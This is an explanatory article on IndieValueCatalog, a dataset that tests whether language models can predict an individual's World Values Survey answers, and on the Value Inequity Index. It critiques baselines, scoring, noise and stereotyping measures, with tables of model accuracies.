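# IndieValueCatalog and the Value Inequity Index: testing whether language models can predict one person's values

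## The survey, the dataset and the prediction task

IndieValueCatalog is a dataset for testing whether a language model can predict what one person thinks. It holds the survey answers of about 93,000 people from around the world, written as short first-person sentences such as "I feel very secure these days". A model reads some of a person's sentences and then predicts which sentences that person would choose from the options for other questions. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset and the Value Inequity Index, which measures how evenly a model succeeds across demographic groups. The four researchers, who work at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published the paper in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational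 Linguistics.

### Individuals instead of groups

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want, and people want different things. Developers who train a model on everyone's pooled judgements risk ending up with one set of values for everybody. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ.

Most such attempts sort people along a dimension the developer picks, such as nationality, personality type or writing style, and adapt the model to each category. Jiang and colleagues object that picking the categories means deciding which differences matter, and that any bias in that decision carries over into the model. The categories are also coarse, so a model that relies on them may stereotype the people in them.

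Earlier evaluations compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in a country or demographic group. A model can do well on that comparison with almost no information about any individual, and using finer categories helps less than one might expect. Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement. A model that answers "agree" at random 60% of the time matches the group perfectly, but it matches a randomly chosen member only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

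Their alternative is individualistic alignment, which means inferring each person's values from that person's own expressed preferences, with no categories fixed beforehand. They call it a maximal version of pluralistic alignment. ("Individualistic" here means "about one individual", not "valuing independence or self-reliance".) They do not build a system that does this, but study a narrower task, individualistic value reasoning, in which a model is given some of a person's value choices and must predict others. A system could predict these choices well and still serve the person badly, because a prediction doesn't determine how the system should use it. But unless it asked people about everything, a system would probably need some of this ability to fit itself to someone's values.

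### The World Values Survey

The task requires many answers from each person and a large number of people from very different places, which few sources offer. Jiang and colleagues used the World Values Survey (WVS), a survey of values and beliefs that grew out of the European Values Study. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded it in 1981, and national teams have since run it in more than 120 societies.

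The dataset uses the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022. According to the survey's record of that wave, each team interviewed a representative sample of adults and aimed for an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. Teams translated the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks. Interviewers conducted about 84% of the interviews face to face, according to December 2021 figures in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey* (2024).

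The dataset most likely covers 64 countries and territories, and 66 at most, rather than the more than 70 countries that Jiang and colleagues report. The final edition of the wave covers 66, with 97,220 respondents, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page of GESIS, the German social-science archive that distributes the data with the WVS. A 2022 edition had 64, and the organisers added India and Uzbekistan in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The larger number may come from an early World Values Survey announcement, *3,...2,...1...We are LIVE!* (2020), which gave a total of 77 that included surveys run with the European Values Study. The extra countries cannot come from the European study, because its respondents answered a different questionnaire that shares only a core with the WVS. The joint file has 231 variables, fewer than the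 253 questions in IndieValueCatalog.

### From question to statement

Question 131 shows how the conversion works. An interviewer asks, "Could you tell me how secure do you feel these days?", and the respondent chooses among very secure, quite secure, not very secure and not at all secure. Jiang and colleagues combine the question with each possible answer to make four self-contained sentences, such as "I feel very secure these days" and "I feel quite secure these days". The sentence that matches the person's answer becomes one of that person's value statements. The other three are the wrong options if the question is used in the test.

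Many questions use a ten-point scale. On question 158, for instance, 1 means complete disagreement and 10 complete agreement with the claim that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. For these questions, the researchers reduce the ten points to four answers that keep the direction and rough strength of the opinion before writing the sentences.

The refined form of the dataset uses sentences at this level of detail. For the polar form, the researchers merge answers on the same side, so "agree strongly" and "agree" both become "agree". "Neither agree nor disagree" stays as a neutral option. Question 131 then has two options, secure and not secure.

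Merging the answers substantially affects how hard the test is. In the United States, IHSN lists 311 people who felt very secure, 1,380 quite secure, 800 not very secure and 92 not at all secure. In polar form, 1,691 felt secure and 892 did not, so guessing "secure" for every American would be right 65% of the time. In refined form, the best single guess, "quite secure", would be right 53% of the time. Polar and refined scores are therefore not comparable. The accuracies of 55% to 65% that Jiang and colleagues report for existing models are polar scores.

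Jiang and colleagues rewrote the survey in a single format. The original mixes multiple choice, rankings and rating scales of different lengths, and some of its wording is fragmentary. They thought that language models would have trouble with the original format, and that asking for an exact point on a ten-point scale would measure noise more than understanding. Using a single format also allows accuracy to be measured the same way throughout and gives a model consistent material to train on. The researchers acknowledge that others with different aims might reasonably convert the survey differently.

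The conversion yields 929 refined statements or 567 polar ones from 253 questions, which fall into the survey's own 13 categories.

| Category | Questions | Polar statements | Refined statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social values, attitudes and stereotypes | 45 | 103 | 145 |
| Happiness and well-being | 11 | 23 | 44 |
| Social capital, trust and membership | 44 | 88 | 163 |
| Economic values | 6 | 12 | 22 |
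| Corruption | 9 | 19 | 37 |
| Migration | 10 | 29 | 33 |
| Security | 21 | 42 | 68 |
| Postmaterialist index (national priorities) | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Science and technology | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Religious values | 12 | 27 | 42 |
| Ethical values and norms | 23 | 46 | 92 |
| Political interest and participation | 35 | 92 | 135 |
| Political culture and regimes | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 253 | 567 | 929 |

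The survey has 259 such questions, but the dataset leaves out five on social capital and one on political participation. The dataset covers 93,279 people, who gave an average of 242 valid answers each, or 22.6 million altogether. Only 15,819 of them answered all 253 questions. The researchers also turned answers to another 31 questions, on demographics such as age, schooling, income and religion, into separate statements like "I'm an immigrant to this country", which they can show to a model or withhold.

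### The test

Jiang and colleagues set aside 800 people, sampled for demographic balance, and kept everyone else available for training. For each of the 800, they hid the answers to 39 probe questions, three from every category. They then drew 50 to 200 of the person's answers to the other 214 questions and used the sentences matching those answers as demonstration statements. The model received these statements and selected one option for each probe question. The researchers repeated the procedure with three different sets of 39 probe questions so that the result would not depend on one choice of questions.

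Every model gets the same prompt, which presents the demonstration statements as the known views of a "Person A" and tells the model to pick the most likely statement from each new group and give a reason for each choice. The temperature is 0, so the model gives its most probable output instead of sampling at random. Jiang and colleagues used a single prompt to save computation, and they list this as a limitation. A different wording might shift the scores.

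A person's score is the share of probe questions on which the model picks the statement that the person chose. With three splits of 39 questions, that is a share of 117 predictions:

Acc(i) = (1 / 117) × Σⱼ Σ_q 1[ŝⱼ(i, q) = s(i, q)]

Here i is the person, j runs over the three splits and q over the 39 probe questions in a split. The person's actual statement is s(i, q), and ŝⱼ(i, q) is the model's choice. The bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. The model's overall accuracy is the plain average over the 800 people:

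Acc = (1 / 800) × Σᵢ Acc(i)

Every category supplies three questions per split, so the six questions on economic values carry as much weight as the 45 on social values. The first and third splits also overlap, because economic values, the postmaterialist index, and science and technology have only six questions each, enough for two splits. For the third, Jiang and colleagues reuse the nine questions these categories supplied to the first (106 to 108, 152 to 154 and 158 to 160). The 117 predictions therefore cover 108 distinct questions, nine of which count twice. The distortion is small, but it falls entirely on those three categories.

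More importantly, some of the "novel cases" closely resemble questions that can appear in the demonstrations. With 200 demonstration statements, the model is given the person's answers to about 93% of the questions outside the probe set. In the second split, for example, the model must predict whether someone believes in hell and in heaven, while the pool of possible demonstrations includes the same person's answers on God and life after death. The test is a fair measure of whether a model can fill gaps in a questionnaire, but it does not cover the harder problem of predicting what a person would want in a situation unlike any survey question.

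### What the answers can bear

Some of the 253 questions do not concern values. In the World Values Survey's master questionnaire, questions 51 to 54 cover hardship and danger at home, such as going without food or medicine. Questions 132 to 138 cover neighbourhood problems such as robberies and drug sales, and questions 201 to 207 ask where people get their news. These 18 questions make up a sixth of the 108 probe questions. A model that gets them right has inferred something about a person's circumstances or habits. The demonstrations can also reveal circumstances. The dataset classes "My family and I have often gone without enough food to eat" as a value statement rather than a demographic one, but it reveals a good deal about income.

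Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that survey questions are static and abstract, and that standard sentences may lose some of what people meant. For example, respondents name up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list of eleven, so a quality that someone left out may have been their sixth choice. The sentences are in English, while many respondents heard the question in another language and with other questions around it. Question 131 opens a run of items on neighbourhood crime, and the survey's data files label it "Secure in neighborhood". If a model is given only the sentence "I feel very secure these days", it could as easily interpret it as being about money or health.

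Each person answered once. The WVS draws new samples for each wave, with rare exceptions such as the Netherlands, where Boukes's *World Value Survey* project follows some of the same people across 2012, 2020 and 2026. So the dataset has no measure of how often a person would repeat an answer a week later. People who waver between "agree" and "disagree" limit the accuracy any model can reach, and nobody knows how far below 100% that limit is. The interview setting also adds some noise. In Venezuela, other people were close enough to follow 36% of the interviews, according to IHSN, and a respondent might answer a question about homosexuality or the government differently with a relative in the room.

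Researchers have also long disputed whether WVS answers mean the same thing everywhere. Much research on the survey combines several answers into a scale, such as one for "emancipative" values, and uses it to compare countries. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that these scales are not comparable across most countries, because the answers in them are not related to each other in the same way from place to place. Christian Welzel and Inglehart, who had built the scales, replied that this was the wrong test and that a country-level scale is valid if it correlates with the things theory links it to, such as democracy. IndieValueCatalog avoids part of the dispute because the model predicts single answers, not combined scores. A prediction can be right even if "religion is important in my life" means something different in Cairo and in Seoul. But the dispute matters again when readers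 treat a correct prediction as an understanding of the person's values, or compare accuracy between countries.

The models may also have seen the survey in training. The WVS gives its data away without registration, its questionnaire is online in several places, and GESIS publishes tables of results by country. A language model trained on large parts of the web has probably seen the questions and many of the national results. That would help it guess what is typical of a country, which is legitimate knowledge but little evidence that it can predict an individual's values. The test would be undermined far more if a model had memorized individual respondents' rows. This seems unlikely for data that circulate mostly as coded numbers, but Jiang and colleagues do not discuss prior exposure among their limitations. Testing the same models on new answers would settle the matter. An eighth wave,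 which the models in the 2024 study cannot have seen, is under way and should finish by the end of 2028, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, a page by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond.

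## Tests of existing language models

### Ten models in 2024

Jiang and colleagues tested ten language models, all released in 2024 or shortly before. Each model read 200 demonstration statements per person and then answered the polar questions, in which answers on the same side count as the same answer. Accuracy ranged from about 56% for Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B to 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random guessing would score 45.4%.

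Six of the ten models scored between 63.5% and 64.7%, and the order among them probably means little, because another model's score differed by about four points between two tables. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 58.2% in the main comparison but 54.3% in a later table, though both used 200 statements. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 54.8% right with no information about the person, which is possible because some answers are common almost everywhere. Fifty statements about the person raised its accuracy to 60.6%, and another 150 raised it to 63.5%. The first fifty statements accounted for two thirds of the total gain of about nine points.

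The gain was very uneven across the survey's categories:

| Category | GPT-4o, no information (%) | GPT-4o, 200 statements (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2 | 72.8 | +35.6 |
| Migration | 32.4 | 52.7 | +20.3 |
| Social capital, trust and membership | 53.9 | 71.8 | +17.9 |
| Political interest and participation | 36.6 | 51.8 | +15.2 |
| Ethical values and norms | 65.5 | 77.8 | +12.3 |
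| Social values, attitudes and stereotypes | 58.9 | 66.9 | +8.0 |
| Corruption | 50.8 | 55.8 | +5.0 |
| Security | 71.8 | 75.3 | +3.5 |
| Science and technology | 67.1 | 67.7 | +0.6 |
| Political culture and regimes | 65.4 | 65.8 | +0.4 |
| Economic values | 58.3 | 58.0 | −0.3 |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7 | 78.6 | −1.1 |
| Postmaterialist index | 34.7 | 30.0 | −4.7 |
| Overall | 54.8 | 63.5 | +8.7 |

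GPT-4o was most accurate on questions about happiness and well-being, but it did slightly better on them when it had no information about the person. Most people give the same answers to these questions, so a good guess about people in general is enough. Ethical values were nearly as easy to predict, and the person's statements improved those predictions. The top five categories in the table account for about nine tenths of the overall gain from the statements.

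Much of that gain seems to come from closely related answers. Given only a person's nine other answers about religion, GPT-4o predicted their answers to the religious questions with 75.9% accuracy, higher than with 200 statements on all subjects. Using only related statements also improved accuracy for security, where 18 statements gave 79.3%, and to a lesser degree for ethics and social capital. A long list of other opinions appears to interfere with the model's use of related answers.

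This may also explain some of the hard categories. Economic values, the postmaterialist index, and science and technology are so small that the demonstrations contain at most three related answers. In all three, the demonstrations either barely improved GPT-4o's score or lowered it. On the postmaterialist questions, which ask people to choose among four national goals, it scored 30.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. But a shortage of related answers can't be the full explanation, because the demonstrations could include 22 answers on political culture and they barely helped.

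### A predictor that ignores the person

Jiang and colleagues compare the ten models without a majority-vote baseline, which they report later in the paper next to the models they trained. For each question, this baseline predicts that everyone will give the most common answer among the roughly 92,000 people in the training set. It scores 64.95% on the polar questions, higher than any of the ten models.

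The best model led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.3 points, and Claude was ahead on one of the three sets of probe questions, so the result is best treated as a tie. Even with 200 facts about each person, the best model did no better than a predictor that had no facts about them.

The baseline used a count of how people around the world had answered, which the models lacked. GPT-4o's guesses about people in general were ten points worse than the real majority answers, and the 200 statements brought it almost level with the baseline. A model could be good at working out how one person differs from others and still score below the baseline because it is wrong about the others. Putting the survey totals in the prompt would help separate this ability from knowledge of how people in general answer.

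An accuracy of 64% is not evidence that a model understands individuals, because anyone with the survey totals could reach that score without a language model or any information about the individual. The models may still have learned something from the statements.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here for another reason. If the majority answer is right 65% of the time, people give a different answer on about 35% of questions, and knowing the person can improve predictions only on those. A model that predicted half of these answers correctly but made as many new mistakes on the other questions would score the same as one that always guessed the majority answer, though it would be much more useful to someone with unusual views.

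A newer model has clearly beaten a majority vote on a similar task. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied 1,052 American adults, and later updated the work with Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. The model predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. A majority vote, which always chooses the sample's most common answer, scored 59.3%. Claude scored 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with those answers and the transcript of a two-hour interview.

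That is a lead of 10 to 13 points, even though the model had fewer easy inferences to make than in IndieValueCatalog, because Park and colleagues had removed questions that closely overlapped with others. But they studied only the United States, where public opinion is very well covered in English-language text. A model can probably predict the typical American answer much better than the typical answer across some 64 countries. The study is good evidence that the 2024 scores understate what current models can do with a person's answers, but it doesn't show what those models would score on the World Values Survey.

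### Can demographics replace value statements?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic information alone cannot approximate a person's values, though their results only partly support this. The conclusion matters to their larger argument because if age, country and religion predicted people's answers just as well, there would be less reason to focus on individuals rather than groups.

| Predictor | Polar (%) | Refined (%) |
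|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 value statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Majority vote | 65.0 | 48.7 |

On the polar questions, GPT-4o was about as accurate with demographics as with 50 value statements (60.3% against 60.6%). With 200 statements, it was three percentage points more accurate than with demographics. Adding demographics to the value statements helped slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. This fits the view that a long enough list of values already contains most of the information demographics would add.

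On the refined questions, which keep the strength of each answer, GPT-4o scored higher with demographics alone (40.7%) than with 200 value statements (35.6%), the reverse of the order on the polar questions. Both scores are well below the majority vote. Demographics were ahead on all three sets of probe questions. When Jiang and colleagues average the polar and refined scores, GPT-4o does best with demographics alone.

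GPT-4o seems to have trouble judging strength. It scored 63.6% when it read refined statements and answered polar questions, so the more detailed statements did not confuse it. If it picked the right side equally often on the refined questions, it chose the right strength in only 56% of those cases, which is close to chance when each side has two strengths. The same calculation gives 75% for the majority vote. These figures are rough because the number of options varies, but they suggest that the model had a poor sense of how strongly people usually express their views.

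Demographics mattered more for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. Adding them to the value statements significantly improved its predictions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model has trouble interpreting a list of opinions and can more easily use a direct description of the person.

Demographics and values also overlap. The 31 demographic questions include religious denomination, ethnic group, language, and parents' education as well as age and sex, and one can infer a good deal about someone's values from a statement such as "I belong to the Muslim religion."

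The later American study supports the conclusion much better. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.4% when given demographics, barely above the majority vote, and nine points higher when given survey answers. They also had the model answer with no information about the person. Its predictions from demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers only 61% of the time. When the model had the interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the real person's answers more often than the generic ones.

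A system that predicted people's values from demographics alone could be right fairly often, but it would make the same predictions for any two people with the same demographic profile, however much they disagreed.

### Lists, profiles and backstories

The way a model receives a person's answers also affects how well it can use them. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of statements with a written profile. It uses the answers of 480 World Values Survey respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. Fourteen "expert agents", which are copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as specialists such as a sociologist of religion, each summarize one part of the questionnaire. One agent covers demographics and the other 13 cover the survey's value categories. A model then reads a respondent's combined profile and answers as that person.

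Wang and colleagues hid one value category at a time and had the model predict the missing answers from the other 12 categories and the demographics. Average accuracy over the 13 categories was 57.4% with written profiles and 52.1% with statement lists in the style of IndieValueCatalog. Without demographics, the profiles scored 54.8%, still higher than the statement lists, which included demographics.

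Hiding a whole category makes this a better test of whether values in one area predict values in another. In the 2024 test, a model could use closely related answers, but here it had to predict religious beliefs from views on subjects such as family, politics and science. The written profiles helped most with religion, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.0%. Accuracy was lower where people's answers were more evenly spread (correlation −0.58), which again suggests that some categories are easy mainly because most people agree.

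Demographics had almost no effect when the profile already covered the subject of the questions. The model reproduced 90.8% of the person's answers with demographics and 90.5% without them. When the profile had nothing on the subject, demographics raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

These scores cannot be compared directly with the 2024 ones because the scoring rule, the model, the people and the choice of hidden questions all differ. Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same broad band as the real answer, so "agree" matches "strongly agree", and on a ten-point scale any two answers from 1 to 4 match. This rule is looser than IndieValueCatalog's refined scoring but stricter in places than its polar scoring, because ten-point scales have a separate middle band and a scale such as "very secure" to "not at all secure" still requires an exact match. Wang and colleagues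 give no majority-vote score for their 480 people, so it is unclear whether 57.4% beats a predictor that ignores the person.

They also compared two other formats, on only 60 of the respondents. The score was 53.0% when they pasted in the original questions and answers, and 54.5% when they turned them into an open-ended life story. The sample is too small to rank the formats with confidence, but the results don't suggest that rewriting the survey as first-person statements makes it easier for a recent model to use, which was one reason for creating IndieValueCatalog in that form.

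*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and found a similar problem with long lists of answers. For each of 100 people, the researchers gave four models up to 232 of the person's answers and tested them on the rest of that person's answers. Three of the four did better with only the three most relevant answers than with all 232. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 29.8% to 40.4%. It reached 45.2% when the researchers turned the answers into a backstory and had the model consider the person's thoughts, feelings and habits separately before choosing. With this method, most of the improvement from adding answers came from the first 100 or so.

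These findings and GPT-4o's results on religion and security suggest that the 2024 test partly measured how well models handle a long, unsorted list. The same models would probably have done better in a system that first picked out the relevant answers or summarized them.

### How consistently people answer

Jiang and colleagues describe accuracies of 55% to 65% as low. These accuracies could be judged against how often people repeat their own answers. World Values Survey data can't be used to measure this, but other studies have asked the same people the same questions twice.

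Park and colleagues had their participants retake the survey after two weeks, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The majority vote scored about 20 points lower. Claude Opus 5.5 closed half of that gap when given survey answers, two thirds when given survey answers and interviews, and about 5% when given only demographics.

Researchers often report such results as a share of human consistency, which makes the figures easy to misread. The first version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant 85% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, and that agents given only demographic data already reached about 70% on the same measure.

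The problem is even clearer in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which built "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans, meaning language models that answer as particular people. The twins were 71.7% accurate, and the people themselves scored 81.7% when they repeated the tasks, so the twins reached 88% of human consistency. But random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of human consistency, because the scoring gave partial credit for close answers. The twins covered a little over half of the distance between random guessing and human consistency.

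The figure of about 80% does not apply to IndieValueCatalog, because the American participants answered different questions with different numbers of options. People probably repeat their answers more often on polar questions, where moving from "agree" to "agree strongly" does not count as a change, and less often on refined ones. If the figure for polar questions were still near 80%, the room for improvement above the majority vote would be about 15 points instead of 35, and the 2024 scores would look less poor.

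A model can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, so human consistency is not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" 20% of the time, depending on mood. Two of this person's answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time. On the other hand, people may remember what they said two weeks earlier, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

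Newer models do not always get closer to the human figure. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several later models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with 71.7% for the original twins. Most of these tasks are experiments on judgement and decision-making, and a person's responses to them may be harder to predict from their other answers than their attitudes are. Park and colleagues likewise found that interviews and survey answers did not help Claude predict choices in economic games.

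Zhang and Ma also checked whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who gave higher answers too. The correlations were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. A model can thus score around 70% while predicting little about how people differ from one another, much as the majority vote does on the World Values Survey.

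## The Value Inequity Index

An average accuracy of 64% could mean 64% for everyone, or 75% for some people and 53% for others. The Value Inequity Index measures such differences between demographic groups. A lower score means more even accuracy across groups.

### How the index works

Jiang and colleagues take one demographic dimension, such as income, and sort the 800 test people into its groups. A group's accuracy is the average over its members:

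Acc(g) = (1 / n) × Σᵢ Acc(i)

They then calculate the standard deviation of the group accuracies, which is roughly how far a typical group lies from the average group:

σ(d) = √[(1 / K) × Σ_g (Acc(g) − M)²]

Here n is the number of people in group g, K is the number of groups in dimension d, and M is the mean of the K group accuracies. The index is the average of these standard deviations over all D dimensions:

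Value Inequity Index = (1 / D) × Σ_d σ(d)

Suppose a model scores 60%, 63% and 66% for people with low, middle and high incomes, and 63% and 64% for men and women. The standard deviation is 2.45 points for income and 0.5 for sex, so the index is 1.47.

The score depends on which dimensions are included. If the example had a third dimension with a standard deviation of 0.5, the index would fall to 1.15, though the model's predictions would be the same. Jiang and colleagues report 13 dimensions in the text of their paper, but the scores in their appendix table are averages over 16. A new model's score would be comparable with the published ones only if it used the same dimensions.

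Each group within a dimension also counts equally, however few people it has. Some dimensions overlap, so a gap between rich and poor can enter the average through both income and social class. The index also relies on predefined categories, which Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid in alignment itself. A model could do badly for people with unusual views in every group without raising its score.

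### Results for the 2024 models

Models with the same overall accuracy can have different index scores. Llama-3.1-70B and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o were both right 63.7% of the time, but Llama scored 1.94 and GPT-4o scored 2.87. The highest score was 3.24, for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B.

Most of the models were far more uneven across continents than between the sexes. The standard deviation across continents ranged from 3.9 to 6.0 points, depending on the model. For sex it ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and even 1.0 means a gap of only two points between men and women. An average over all dimensions hides this difference, so the scores for single dimensions are more useful than the index.

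The index also doesn't show which groups a model predicts best. Llama-3.1-8B did best for people from Oceania, people with high incomes and people who called themselves upper middle class. If it had done best for the poorest people by the same margins, its score would have been identical.

### Even accuracy can be poor accuracy

A model that guesses at random would get a nearly perfect score on the index, because it would be right about 45% of the time in every group. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for a similar measure in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They had models predict how different groups of people in 59 countries would answer the World Values Survey, and compared the predicted and real spreads of answers. To measure inequality between countries, they divided the standard deviation of accuracy by its mean.

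Dividing by the mean makes a three-point gap count for more when accuracy is low. It does not help with a model that is equally bad everywhere, because the spread is zero and so is the result. Jian and colleagues therefore also report a combined score, the square root of average error times relative spread, on which lower is better. But a model with no spread would get a perfect zero on this score too, however large its errors. They also report average accuracy separately, which works better. The Value Inequity Index also needs an accuracy figure beside it, and the comparison between Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o is informative because their accuracy was the same.

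### Noise from small groups

Group accuracies differ partly by chance, especially when groups are small. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that this chance variation makes several common measures of the spread between groups, including the variance, too high on average.

A rough calculation, which Jiang and colleagues do not make, shows the size of the problem. The 800 test people come from some 64 countries, or about 12 per country, and the model makes 117 predictions for each person. Suppose its true accuracy is 64% in every country. The measured accuracy for a country would still vary by about

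√[0.64 × 0.36 / (12 × 117)] ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. So a perfectly even model would appear to have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across countries. The real noise is probably larger, because the calculation treats all predictions as independent and ignores the fact that some people are more predictable than others. If people's true accuracies had a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, that alone would add about 2.3 points of noise to a country's average (8 / √12).

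There is a standard correction, which the slides of *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) set out:

corrected variance = max(0, observed variance − average squared standard error of the groups)

Correcting for a standard error of 1.3 points would reduce an observed standard deviation of 4.0 to 3.8, and one of 1.5 to about 0.7. Noise therefore matters little for large gaps but can account for much of a small one. The slides also warn against comparing uncorrected measures across different ways of grouping people, because small groups inflate the measure more than large ones. This affects the comparison between continents and sexes, although that difference is probably too large for noise to explain.

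The gap between two models' scores, such as 1.94 and 2.87, is more informative than either score alone, because every model answered for the same 800 people. If the people sampled from one country were unusually predictable, that would affect all the models in a similar way.

### Some groups are easier to predict

A model can also be more accurate for one group because that group's members agree with each other more. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another agree with a statement. Someone who knows only each group's majority answer, and always guesses it, will be right 80% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. The standard deviation of the two accuracies is 10 points, even though the person knows as much about one group as the other.

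Shannon's evenness index measures how evenly a group's answers are spread over the available options:

J = −Σ p × ln(p) / ln(k)

Here p is the share of the group that chose an option, and the sum runs over all k options. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every option is equally popular. In the example, it is 0.72 for the group that agrees 80% of the time and 0.97 for the one that agrees 60% of the time.

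The high accuracy for Oceania may be partly because all the respondents in that group are from New Zealand. People in one country probably agree with each other more than people across a continent such as Africa, whose respondents include both Egyptians and Kenyans. The models may also have learned more about New Zealand because its people write in English. The index can't separate these explanations, and a sample from one country is weak evidence about Oceania as a whole.

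A fairer test would compare the model's accuracy in each group with that of a majority vote within the same group. If a model beat the majority vote by ten points among New Zealanders and by two among Kenyans, agreement within the groups would be much less likely to explain the difference.

### Higher accuracy with wider gaps

Better methods do not necessarily make accuracy more even. In the ExpertIVS study, written profiles beat lists of value statements by about five points on hidden categories, but the gains that Wang and colleagues report by country were very unequal:

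| Country | Statement lists (%) | Written profiles (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 54.1 | 67.8 | +13.7 |
| United States | 50.6 | 61.7 | +11.1 |
| Germany | 58.1 | 67.1 | +9.0 |
| Canada | 56.5 | 64.1 | +7.6 |
| Japan | 49.8 | 54.8 | +5.0 |
| Brazil | 47.0 | 51.8 | +4.8 |
| India | 48.1 | 52.8 | +4.7 |
| Russia | 48.0 | 50.9 | +2.9 |
| Bolivia | 49.4 | 50.9 | +1.5 |
| China | 57.6 | 58.9 | +1.3 |
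| Kenya | 48.3 | 49.3 | +1.0 |
| Egypt | 58.2 | 58.3 | +0.1 |

Wang and colleagues do not report the spread for this test, but their figures give a standard deviation across countries of 4.2 points with statement lists and 6.3 with written profiles. The gap between the highest and lowest country accuracy grew from 11.2 to 18.5 points. Egypt's accuracy hardly changed, but its rank among the 12 countries fell from first with statement lists to sixth with profiles.

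The researchers treat the gains in all 12 countries as evidence that the method works across cultures. They suggest that it helps most where people's values are more varied and conflicting, because a profile can resolve apparent contradictions in a list. But the four largest gains were all in rich Western countries, so the model may have been better at predicting which opinions people there tend to hold together. This would fit Jian and colleagues' finding that models simulate people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

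The large differences in accuracy between countries appeared when the model had to infer answers it had not been given. When the profile already covered the subject of the questions, accuracy ranged only from 88.1% in Russia to 93.6% in China, with a standard deviation of 1.45 points, so the model does not seem to have trouble reading the profiles of people from poorer countries.

No country's average fell under the new method, so it would be odd to call it worse. Yet the old method would score better on a measure like the Value Inequity Index. Choosing between them means deciding whether large gains for some people are worth a wider gap, and the index can't be used to decide that.

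Jian and colleagues also found that higher average accuracy does not reliably bring more equality. Giving a model additional information more often improved both. Further training in a particular language made predictions more accurate for speakers of that language, but unevenly. Training on people's preferences between answers did not systematically improve accuracy or equality.

### Stereotyped predictions

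The Value Inequity Index measures how much a model's accuracy varies between groups, not whether the model stereotypes them. Suppose a model gives every Swede one set of answers and every Egyptian another, and is right 64% of the time for both. It would score zero for country, the best possible score, while ignoring every difference within each country. A model could also be much less accurate for Egyptians than for Swedes without treating Egyptians as alike.

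Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tried to measure stereotyping directly. They took 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the World Values Survey and gave seven models each person's demographic profile (age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status). They defined the centre of each demographic group as the median human answer to each question. They counted how often a model's answers for a person were closer to this centre than the person's real answers were. When they used another member of the same group in place of a model, this happened about 50% of the time.

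The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between a model's answers and the person's. They also tested the models with no information about the person, and with conversations that spread demographic clues over several turns.

| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Closer to group centre, profile (%) | Closer to group centre, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
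| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2 | 71.7 |

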